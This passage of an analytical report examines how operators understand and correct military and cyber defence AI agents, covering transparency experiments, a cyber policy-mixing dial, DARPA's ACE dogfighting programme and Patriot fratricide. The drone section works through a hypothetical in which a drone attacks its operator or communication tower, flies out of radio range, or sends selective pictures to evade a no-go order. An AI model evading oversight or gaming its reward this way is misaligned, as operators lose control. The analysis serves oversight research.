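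| RoboLeader's message | Map shows the current route's hazards | Map shows both routes' hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Baseline | Baseline |
| Recommendation and reason | Less complacency | Little effect on complacency |
| Recommendation, reason and time of the information | Complacency returned, performance fell and trust was less well calibrated | Performance fell and decisions were quicker, which suggests complacency |

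When the map showed only the current route, the reason probably helped because the participant could check it. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of traffic, and the commander had just said that the traffic had cleared, the participant could see that the advice was wrong. The time should have helped too, since it showed how old the information was. But a six-minute-old report may be useless for traffic and still useful for fog, and RoboLeader did not show whether a report was still useful. Wright and colleagues blame the ambiguity that the time created. The confidence scores in the naval game could be misread in a similar way.

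In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), the same researchers analyzed eye movements and responses and concluded that participants who received the most detail were more likely overwhelmed than complacent, whereas those who received no reason were probably complacent. These problems call for different designs, because an operator who has stopped checking needs a prompt to check, while one who is overwhelmed needs a shorter message or fewer other tasks.

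When the map showed both routes, participants could judge the detour for themselves, and differences between individuals mattered more than the reason did. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, list gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in one's own attention as recurring influences in the RoboLeader studies. They recommend fitting training and displays to the person, and interpret the convoy results as favouring short reasons over unnecessary detail.

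These conditions matter more for minimal workable insight than the total amount of information. A short reason helps an operator who knows little about the alternatives, provided she has another source to check it against. If she can already see the hazards on both routes, the reason may add little. More detail helps only when she knows what it implies for her choice. This may be why disclosing uncertainty did no harm in Mercado and colleagues' study. An operator who is told that a plan may fail can use that directly in deciding whether to accept it, whereas she has to interpret the age of a report first. Barnes and colleagues say that the disclosure made an imperfect agent more useful because operators knew the agent's limits.

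The evidence is narrow. The 60 people who completed the experiment with the simpler map were students and local residents with an average age of 21. Barnes and colleagues also acknowledge that the studies examined separate decisions, each "a frozen slice of time", so they did not test whether explanations help when one decision limits the next, as it did in the naval game. RoboLeader could give its reason in a sentence, but a deep neural network may need an extra layer of software to do so, which the operator would also have to trust. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes the same trade-off in simulations based on the three levels. Performance and trust improved, but under some conditions operators had more work and took longer to decide.

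### Civilian controllers and their own standards

Experienced professionals may use explanations differently from students. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary sessions in which civilian air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk followed written rules, and Falcon calculated efficient plans for several aircraft together. Neither agent had learned its behaviour from data. For any chosen aircraft, the display marked the "relevant" traffic, the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

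Like a saliency map, this display shows what affected a decision, but in a category that controllers already use, so they could say exactly where Hawk had gone wrong. It had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, although the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The controllers were baffled when Hawk kept steering another aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret.

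When the controllers saw how the agents worked, they often judged them to fall short of good controlling rather than simply trusting them. One described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The controllers' professional knowledge gave them a standard for judging the agents, which the students on the convoy task lacked. The study shows that experts can criticise what they see, but it does not show whether they can predict what an agent will do next. Procter and colleagues did not ask the controllers to predict an agent's next instruction, and they do not say how many controllers took part.

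### Persuasion, prediction and repair

Critics worry that a fluent explanation might make an operator more willing to rely on an agent without helping her predict what it will do. The formal logic experiment gives this worry some support, since participants preferred the English text to the formulas and decision trees but judged the rules no more accurately with it. A display that users like but learn little from could also satisfy a legal duty to make a system explainable. Trust scores cannot show whether an explanation informed people or only persuaded them. In the Army experiments that Barnes and colleagues reviewed, trust stayed level or rose as agents became more transparent, but that is desirable only where the agents were reliable enough to justify the trust.

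*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usual tests by the definition of understanding each is based on. Ratings of satisfaction and trust measure whether people feel they understand. Fidelity tests measure whether a simpler model gives much the same results as the agent, which can be true even if nobody can follow the simpler model. Prediction tests measure whether someone can foresee the agent's output.

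The evidence from tests of what people can do is mixed. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment by Olson and colleagues in which non-experts studied a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they viewed altered game screens that showed what would have changed the agent's decision. Rachum and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which no explanation method helped a language model predict a system's behaviour better than it did without one.

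Rachum and colleagues propose a harder test of whether an explanation helps someone fix a broken agent. A coding agent built on a language model would receive a faulty reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method. It would try to repair the faulty agent and be scored on the repaired agent's performance. For comparison, it would also attempt the repair without an explanation. In one planned fault, the discount factor γ is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is two steps beyond one worth 1 then counts for only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, so the agent takes the smaller treasure. When the researchers published this design in August 2026, they had not yet run the test.

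A soldier would need a different version of the test, because she can't open the program and change γ as the coding agent can. If she works out that her robot is short-sighted, she can only rate it, take over or demonstrate a better route. None of the experiments with displays let people retrain the agent they had studied, so it is still unknown whether a good explanation leads to a good correction. To find out, researchers could give operators the ways of correcting the agent that they will have in the field, and show the explanation to only half of them. They could then let the policy update and measure how it performs in situations that nobody corrected.

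## Changing a cyber defence agent's priorities without retraining it

During a cyberattack, an operator may want to change a defence agent's priorities within minutes, which leaves no time to retrain it. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) propose a correction she could make immediately. The agent keeps its trained policy, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how much a second policy, built from her priorities, influences each action. Changing the number doesn't alter what the agent has learned, as a rating would, so she can undo the change by restoring the earlier number. Kitware, an American software company, did the work with funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

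### A reward that leaves out three servers

The researchers used CybORG, a simulator in which a software attacker and a software defender both act every turn. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense* calls such training environments "cyber gyms". The scenario is a modified version of one from an open competition called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE).

The smallest network has 16 machines. The attacker looks for weak ones, takes control of them and tries to degrade the services they run. The defender can monitor the network, remove malware, set up decoys or restore a machine from a clean copy. Counting each action on each machine separately, it has 178 options per turn. Its reward is

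r = −0.1(hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

Here "hosts" and "servers" count the ordinary machines and servers the attacker controls. "Restore" is 1 if the defender restored a machine that turn, which is penalised because it interrupts service, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker degraded a service. The best possible reward is 0. If the attacker holds three ordinary machines and one server while the defender restores something, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. If the attacker also degrades a service, the reward falls to −12.2.

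This sum leaves out three servers: the database, the front-end server that users connect to, and the authentication server that checks their log-ins. The agent therefore loses no points if an attacker takes over the database. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent defended the rest of the network well but left these three servers as exposed as they were under a defender that only monitored.

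Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately left the servers out of the reward so that it would conflict with the operator's priorities. Their experiment shows what such an omission does, but not how often real rewards contain one. Even a complete reward fixes the balance between aims before anyone knows what an attack will look like. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, a study for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, that the end user cannot then change that balance. An agent trained to protect a server may restore it so often that the people who need it cannot use it.

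### Mixing two policies

The operator's correction works through one formula:

π = (1 − α)π_RL + α π_align

π_RL is the policy from reinforcement learning, π_align is the alignment policy, which favours the operator's priorities, and α is the dial. Suppose the agent has only three options.

| Action | Trained policy | Alignment policy | Mixture at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the operational server | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
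| Restore the database | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The probability of restoring the database is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, up from 0.3. Drawing an action from this mixture is the same as tossing a coin at each turn to decide which policy chooses. With a setting of 0.5, the agent therefore follows each policy on about half its turns, rather than searching for an action that serves both aims. This could interrupt a job that takes several turns, such as monitoring a machine to find a malicious process and then removing the process.

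The alignment policy scores each action by its predicted effect on three things. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity that they cannot alter it, and availability that legitimate users can reach the services. The software links confidentiality to the authentication and database servers, integrity to the authentication and front-end servers, and availability to all three. An action scores well if it prevents or repairs damage to a server on the relevant list. The software then measures how far each action falls short of the best attainable scores:

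d = √[Σ(zᵢ − τᵢ)²]

where zᵢ is the action's score for priority i and τᵢ is the target. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−d). If restoring the database meets the target exactly and the other two actions each fall short by 2, the three values are 0.135, 1 and 0.135. Dividing by their total gives 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, which is roughly the alignment policy in the table. The scores cover only the next step, so this policy does not plan ahead.

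In the adaptive version, a rule sets α to 1 when the defender observes the attacker affecting any server on the chosen list, and to 0 otherwise. The operator no longer has to pick a number, but α switches to 1 at least one turn after the damage, and damage the defender cannot observe does not trigger the switch.

### What the dial gained and cost

Mujtaba and colleagues trained five agents for each setting and ran each through 100 games. The table gives results for the confidentiality priority against an attacker that wanders the network looking for the three servers. The alignment score is the share of turns on which the agent chose an action that fitted the priority. Damage combines harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, weighted 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

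| Defender | Alignment, 16 machines | Damage | Reward | Alignment, 61 machines | Damage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | 0.00 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.00 | 0.63 | −9,248 |
| Trained policy alone | 0.00 | 0.61 | −588 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| Dial at 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −991 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −4,560 |
| Dial at 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | −3,648 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −16,992 |
| Adaptive switch | 0.52 | 0.28 | −970 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −4,332 |
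| Bonus during training | 0.90 | 0.27 | −723 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −4,028 |

Games on the largest network lasted 500 turns instead of 200, so rewards are comparable only within a network.

Turning the dial from 0.5 to 1 doubles the alignment score, but hardly reduces the damage and nearly quadruples the lost reward. At 1, the agent earns less reward than a defender that takes no defensive action. An operator who watched only the alignment score would set the dial to 1, giving up the defence of the rest of the network for almost no further reduction in damage.

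The adaptive switch lost between 55% and 87% more reward than the trained policy alone across the four network sizes. Against this attacker, it did little better than an agent with the dial fixed at 0.5. Its advantage was clearer against an attacker that ignored the three servers. On the smallest network, it lost 731 points, almost the same as the trained policy's 729, while an agent with the dial fixed at 1 lost 2,964. Against an attacker that knew the network and went straight for the confidential servers, damage was also lower with the switch, at 0.17 compared with 0.28 with the dial fixed at 0.5.

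The names of the priorities can be misleading. Availability covers all three servers, so an operator who selects it also defends the two that matter for confidentiality. On the smallest network with the dial at 1, choosing availability reduced damage to 0.09, compared with 0.27 for confidentiality and 0.51 for integrity.

Prioritising availability also lost the agent by far the most points. With the dial at 1 on the largest network, it lost 47,764. Under the published formula, even losing all 61 machines on every turn would take away at most 36,000 points, so the software probably applies a penalty that the formula leaves out. An operator could not use the formula to work out how many points this setting would lose.

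Developers can also train a priority into the agent by adding a bonus to its reward. This worked best on the smallest network, where damage was as low as with the dial at 1 and the agent lost far less reward. But every change of priority requires a new training run, and the method worked less well as the network grew. For confidentiality, the alignment score fell from 0.90 to 0.72, 0.55 and finally 0.06. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that, with so many more situations and actions, the agent received the bonus too rarely to learn from it.

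The researchers call this a collapse, which is accurate for availability. On the largest network, agents trained with the availability bonus had an alignment score of 0.00 and suffered as much damage as the agent trained without it. "Collapse" is too strong a word for confidentiality, because damage rose only to 0.35 even though the agents seldom chose the approved actions. The dial avoids retraining when priorities change, but the researchers still trained new agents for each size of network.

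### Choosing a setting

Mujtaba and colleagues looked for the point on the dial beyond which each gain in alignment reduces reward much more sharply. They say this point is higher when the attacker ignores the three servers, but their published estimates suggest the reverse, at 0.65 to 0.77 for that attacker and 0.75 to 0.79 for the one that seeks the servers out. Both ranges are based on the alignment score, so they may be too high for an operator who cares about damage. The operator may also not know which kind of attacker they face.

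Equal changes in a priority's weight can also have very unequal effects. O'Driscoll and colleagues trained 11 policies for a similar computer network, each with a different balance between security and users' access to services. Raising the weight on access from 0 to 0.2 changed little. Between 0.3 and 0.6, users gained a lot of access with little loss of security, but above that range security fell sharply for little further gain in access. Switching between two of these policies halfway through a game changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The researchers also trained a single neural network that takes a target for each aim as input, but it behaved in much the same way whatever targets they set. An operator using it could believe she had changed the agent's priorities when its behaviour had barely changed.

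The dial works in both directions. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) first used it to make agents in text-based adventure games behave less harmfully, which lowered their scores. When they turned it the other way on agents that had learned to avoid harm, much of the deception and killing returned. They present this as useful flexibility for cases where the original training was wrong. In a military system, the same flexibility would let whoever controls the dial remove a restraint that testers had relied on. Steering could also have side effects. Agents that killed less tended to deceive more, probably because deception was often the milder alternative in the games.

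### A score that decides when to ask a person

A different design keeps the agent's priorities fixed and refers doubtful cases to a person for a decision. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) describe such a system for critical infrastructure in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It has two learned policies, one rewarded in training for stopping threats and the other for opposing interventions that lack evidence. Both choose from a restricted list of actions, so the system cannot, for example, declare a threat dealt with before gathering evidence.

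For each decision, the software calculates a reliability score between 0 and 1:

score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

- Clarity is high when a few features of the data account for the recommendation and small changes in the data do not alter it.
- Completeness is high when the training record contains many similar situations, with varied actions and many features contributing.
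- Confidence is high when the recommended action is well ahead of the alternatives, its estimated value is stable and the two policies agree.

The system refers the case to a person if the score falls below a threshold or the two policies disagree too much. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by fitting the score to correct answers from benchmark data, but did not give a numerical value for the threshold.

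Adding the parts together can hide a low score on the one that matters. Suppose the weights are equal and the threshold is 0.65. An unfamiliar attack might score 0.95 for clarity, 0.10 for completeness and 0.95 for confidence. The average is 0.67, so the system acts by itself even though it has rarely met such a situation. A routine case that scores 0.67 on all three parts gets the same average. Clarity and completeness also conflict, since clarity rises when a few features dominate and completeness rises when many contribute.

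Agreement between the policies can be misleading. They have the same network design and receive the same data, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may share blind spots. If both misread an attack in the same way, their agreement raises the score.

The timing of the referral is also unclear. According to the text, the system suspends action when the policies disagree strongly, but in the step-by-step procedure the software simulates or executes the action before it calculates the score. An operator would need to know whether she was being asked to approve an action or being notified of one already taken.

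On a public set of network traffic recorded in a laboratory, the system raised false alarms in 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% for the best of three existing detectors. It caught 96% of attacks. These figures measure detection, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many cases the system referred or how many wrong decisions passed the threshold. They report that the score rises with agreement between the policies, but the score is calculated partly from that agreement.

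### What each design asks of the operator

An operator can use the dial without knowing anything about the agent's neural network, but she has to know which servers her chosen priority covers, which parts of the computer network will lose protection, and roughly how much they will lose at each setting. The provisional definition of minimal workable insight includes knowing what a correction will change, and for the dial that must include the damage it will allow elsewhere.

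The referral system gives the analyst less to do from minute to minute, because the software detects unusual conditions for her. But she has to know which kinds of unusual case it would never refer to her, and she cannot learn that from the cases it does refer. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a "fatigue budget" that would limit how many cases an analyst receives in a given period and postpone the less risky ones. She could then see few new cases either because little is wrong or because she has reached her limit.

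Neither study tested human operators. In the dial experiments, either the researchers or a fixed rule chose the value of α, and Zhang and colleagues leave decision times, overrides and mental workload to future work. Human defenders played a CAGE scenario in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), so tests with people are feasible. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) gave a prototype agent to three of six teams, chosen at random, at a NATO exercise in Estonia. The exercise showed that the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work.

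A related experiment suggests that showing defenders probabilities may not help them much. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 software and IT workers defend a six-part network against a learning attacker for 40 rounds. Half of them saw probabilities based on a model of the attacker's behaviour, but they protected the data no more reliably than the others. The study could have missed a modest benefit, and participants chose which version to play. Aref and colleagues also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which a confidence display helped people when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy and hurt them when it did not. A reliability score fitted to laboratory traffic could do the same harm on a network where it no longer matches the system's accuracy.

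In both versions of Aref and colleagues' game, people were more likely to defend the same part of the network again after a success than after a failure. An operator with a dial might likewise move it back after one bad turn. At a setting of 0.5, that turn may have gone badly only because the coin toss selected the other policy.

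## Pilots, test engineers and learning agents in combat aircraft

In Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA began in 2019, pilots sat in a fighter while a learning agent flew it. This put lives at risk, unlike the experiments with cyber defence agents. ACE set out to automate close-range air combat and to build pilots' trust in the software. Its test pilots worked beside the engineers who retrained the agents. A pilot who leads uncrewed aircraft into combat will probably have to command agents that other people have trained, so she needs a different kind of insight from the test pilots.

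### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

ACE started with the dogfight, a fight between aircraft close enough for their pilots to see each other. Human pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before they move on to missions such as escorting other aircraft, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes one of the early agents. That agent had several policies, each specialised for one part of a fight, and learned which one to use at each point in the fight.

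The trials ended in August 2020 with a contest between eight companies' agents in simulated F-16s. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The agent had a large advantage because the simulator gave it perfect information about both aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) reported that such information is never available in real combat. DARPA's longer-term plan was for an agent to handle the dogfight while the pilot on board managed the wider battle and supervised several other aircraft.

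The programme then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which shared the flights with ACE, says agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents, and AFRL's agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose.

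Kohler (2024) reports in the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

Kohler counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The line count reflects how heavily the team reworked the software, but not how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining replaces a neural network's weights and can alter everything the agent does without changing a line of code.

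Safety pilots on board could independently disengage the agent, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew safely in those fights, but much weaker evidence that a pilot would have caught a dangerous manoeuvre in time, because no pilot had to.

### How a correction reaches the aircraft

ACE's agents learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations that rewarded good actions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. At first the simulations had no rule against breaking the aircraft, so an agent could have won with a turn that would overload a real F-16. Any pilot would have taken that rule for granted, but the team had to add structural limits to the agents' training before the live flights.

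According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the Defense Department says the team also trained and tested agents to avoid collisions, obey combat training rules and keep a clear avenue of fire. The team had no formal verification, a mathematical proof that software will always obey a rule. It relied on trials, which can miss situations nobody thought to try.

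Officials describe the parts of this correction loop but do not describe any single correction from start to finish. The table reconstructs the loop from their descriptions, and its last two columns are inferences from how such agents learn.

| Step | Who acts | What they know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a manoeuvre and judge it | Pilots, with engineers | What the aircraft did and which rule it broke | Why the policy chose it |
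| Find the cause | Pilots and engineers | Flight data, reward and simulator settings | Whether the reward, the policy or the simulator was at fault |
| Change something and retrain | Engineers | Exactly what they changed | What else the new policy will do differently |
| Test in simulation | Engineers | How often the agent broke the rules there | How the real aircraft will differ |
| Reload and fly | Safety pilots | How to disengage the agent | What it will do in untested situations |

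Finding the cause can be difficult. Suppose a training rule requires aircraft to stay 1,000 feet apart, and an agent passes its opponent at 850 feet (both numbers are invented). The pilot reports that the agent came too close. The engineers could respond in three ways.

- They could change the reward and take away 10 points for every pass inside 1,000 feet. If a win is worth 100 points, the agent will still break the rule whenever a close pass raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.
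- They could add a constraint, so that separate software turns the aircraft away before it gets too close. This protects both pilots at once. But an agent that never trained with the constraint may find itself in positions it has not learned to fight from.
- They could correct the simulation. Perhaps the simulated F-16 turns more tightly than the real one, and the manoeuvre that passed at 850 feet in the air passes at 1,050 feet in the simulator.

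In the last case, retraining with the new penalty would not change the dangerous manoeuvre, because the agent never breaks the rule in the simulator and so never loses the 10 points. The engineers would have to fix the model of the aircraft, or penalise simulated passes inside 1,200 feet to allow for the 200-foot error. The pilot's complaint was correct, but the engineers could not tell from it which repair to make.

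Such mismatches are normal. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first flights had no major problems but differed from the simulations. Real sensors are another possible cause. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026. An agent that relies on such a sensor may make a bad turn because its policy is poor, or because it responded sensibly to a wrong position from the sensor.

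Engineers can also change agents very quickly. They switched agents on the X-62A in minutes, and AFRL's team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. An official said the aircraft's safety trip system let the team do this without airworthiness problems. The engineers could experiment with the agent because the aircraft's safety did not depend on it alone. But a pilot who had learned an agent's habits in the morning might fly with a version that behaved differently that afternoon.

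### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

The programme also studied how pilots behave when an agent is flying and they have other work to do. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted two-seat L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. In one experiment, nine pilots managed a wider mission while an agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and mental workload and measured their performance on the mission task. DARPA followed the early L-29 flights with a simulator event in January 2023 and planned further trust flights in the X-62A.

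These measurements are as ambiguous as the Marines' glances at their robot. A pilot may keep watching the dogfight because she distrusts the agent or because sitting through a dogfight is frightening.

SoarTech, a company that worked on the trust research, planned to find out whether pilots' trust was calibrated. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* says that the company first modelled trust from pilots' interactions with the system and their physiological data, and would then compare it with the agent's capabilities. Takeovers would be especially informative, because a pilot who takes control during a safe manoeuvre trusts the agent too little, while one who doesn't intervene in a dangerous manoeuvre trusts it too much or has stopped watching.

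Attention may be easier to correct than trust. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell tested a system designed to calibrate the pilot's attention. Pilots with the system performed their tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload.

### A penalty for one bad act

A story that spread in June 2023 illustrates a badly specified correction, although nobody ran the test it describes. Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference, and the society's summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, presented it as a simulated test. In the story, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, and it attacked the operator when refused permission. The drone's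 trainers then penalised it for killing the operator, and, as Aviacionline recounts, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

An Air Force spokesperson said no such simulation had taken place (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton said he "misspoke" and that the story was a thought experiment. In a correction reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, he added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

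The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but arithmetic shows the fault in the reward. Suppose a destroyed missile site is worth 10 points, each penalty is 50 points, and the operator has just said "no-go".

| What the drone does | Original reward | Penalty for attacking the operator | Penalty for destroying the tower as well | Both penalties, and points only for approved sites |
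|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks the operator, then the site | 10 | −40 | −40 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower, then the site | 10 | 10 | −40 | −50 |
| Flies out of radio range before the order arrives, then attacks the site | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The original reward gives the drone points for destroying sites whether or not the operator approves. Each of the two penalties removes the incentive for only one way of evading her, and the drone still gains 10 points from the others. The trainers can add more penalties, but only for tricks they have thought of, while training searches for any action that scores well.

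In the last column, the trainers correct the drone's goal, and it no longer gains anything by disobeying. But if the operator decides from pictures that the drone selects, the drone can still get more approvals by sending only the pictures that make a doubtful site look certain.

The story leaves out how the drone would have learned this behavior. An agent can learn to attack a tower only if its simulation contains a tower and the agent tries the attack and finds that it increases its reward. A drone trained in a simulation with no operator could not learn to attack an operator or to keep away from one.

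Developers can avoid some of these problems by enforcing a limit outside the reward, so that the agent cannot break it to earn more points. In April 2026 the Air Force tested such rules on the X-62A. According to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the rules are meant to keep an autonomous vehicle within operational limits that its users set. This approach still depends on the users thinking of the right limits.

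### Uncrewed wingmen and crowded cockpits

AFRL's agents have already flown an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, with no pilot on board to take over. Edwards Air Force Base says that they first went through millions of hours of simulation and ten flights on the X-62A. In July, DARPA (2026) reported that an agent had also flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet while a pilot monitored it and could use a switch to change between human and AI control. The next phase will test several agents together beyond visual range, to prepare for pilots who command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

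The US Air Force plans to field such teams with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semiautonomous jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that two designs are in production and that the service wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air. Nobody has settled how many aircraft each pilot will command, but past proposals range from three to eight.

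Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators, and that connecting every sensor to the pilot could make it worse. He thinks the complexity should be hidden from pilots. Deciding where to point and what to shoot should be about as intuitive as turning on a phone, which takes only a touch despite the complicated electronics inside.

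The Army's convoy experiments support the comparison with a phone on the amount of detail, but the comparison is less convincing on prediction. A phone turns on every time, whereas a learned policy may respond to the same order differently when the enemy's position or the drone's fuel changes. A pilot can easily press a button marked "defend me", but she also has to know whether the drone will stay beside her or fly out to meet the enemy, which she can't learn from a button.

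The pilot may not have time to find this out during the fight. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 that a person who tries to intervene will lose, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond. He is probably right about close dogfights. But speed matters less for decisions the pilot can make minutes earlier, such as where a drone may fly and when it must return. She also most needs to predict the drone's behaviour when making these decisions.

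### Practising with learned agents

Cropsey wants pilots to make their mistakes in simulation before anyone's life is at risk. Kendall, now out of office, also recommends simulations and exercises. He says in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) that trust needs a basis that operators build up over time. Live practice has also begun. F-35s have flown with both new designs in tests, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* describes preparations to try the aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise.

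*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss system that could let people practise with learned agents at much lower cost. It connects the agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations already use. People sit in a mock cockpit and fly with or against the agents, and several people can join the same battle.

Each agent has three policies for controlling its aircraft. One attacks aggressively, one tries to get behind the enemy and one flees. A "commander" policy decides which one to use. The agents trained by fighting copies of themselves in progressively harder tasks. They won 80% of simulated ten-against-ten battles against enemies that used the three policies in fixed proportions.

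This structure could help a pilot build a mental model of the agent, because three named behaviours are easier to learn than one large policy, and she can use a description like "it has switched from attacking to fleeing" in flight. But the names describe what the developers trained each policy to do, so she would still have to learn how each one behaves and when the commander policy switches between them.

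VR-Forces cannot train the agents, so they learn in a separate simulator with its own flight model. Once the agents are connected to VR-Forces, that simulator can keep calculating how their aircraft move, or it can send their actions to VR-Forces, which then calculates the movement. The problem of the 850-foot pass could recur in the second arrangement, because the agents would be flying aircraft that respond differently from the ones they trained on.

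So far people can fight the agents but cannot correct them. Selmonaj and colleagues plan to collect pilots' feedback and train agents to imitate people, but they report no test of what pilots learn from fighting the agents. They expect the agents' unfamiliar manoeuvres to be valuable in training. That is plausible when the agent is an opponent, because real enemies also surprise pilots, but a wingman that manoeuvres in unfamiliar ways could cause a collision.

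### What a test pilot and a line pilot need to know

A test pilot has to understand the agent well enough to help change it. She needs to know what its reward and constraints cover, where the simulator differs from the real aircraft, and which situations the last round of tests left out. With that knowledge, she can ask for a wider margin in training instead of only reporting that the agent flew too close. Some test pilots also build training environments. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one, built by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, in which researchers can easily change what an agent observes, which actions it can take and what task it has.

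A line pilot, who flies in an ordinary squadron, needs almost none of this. She cannot alter the reward, and knowing its value will not help her when an enemy aircraft is approaching. She needs to know what each order will make her wingmen do, which limits they will keep to and what they will do if the radio link fails. She also needs some sign that a wingman has left the conditions in which its testers found it reliable, and an interface that removes this sign to save her attention is too simple.

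Her practice should therefore include failures, because a simulated wingman that always performs well would teach her to rely on it but not when to stop relying on it. The simulator must also use the same version of the agent as the aircraft. ACE's engineers could load a new version from a laptop beside the plane, and the safety pilot was part of the team that had asked for the change. A squadron pilot would need someone to tell her, in terms of manoeuvres, what the wingman now does differently.

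A pilot can still contribute to an agent's later training through her reports. Suppose she says after a mission that the agent flying as her wingman left her exposed. The engineers would have to find out whether the policy, its sensor or her own order was responsible, and she could help by recording what she had expected the agent to do. If they retrain the agent in response and send the new version to every squadron, her complaint will also change how it flies with pilots who have never heard of the incident.

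## Checking a machine's targets: Patriot in 2003 and Maven in 2026

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice failed to stop the system's mistakes, and Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports three deaths.

Patriot's software followed rules that programmers had written, so it was not a learning agent. ARI, an American policy group, contrasts such "if-then" code with trained systems because engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Engineers can do this afterwards, but the soldiers at the console had to judge the software's output within moments and understood it only in part. Patriot therefore shows that much of the problem of partial understanding exists even when a machine does not learn.

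### What the Patriot crews had been taught

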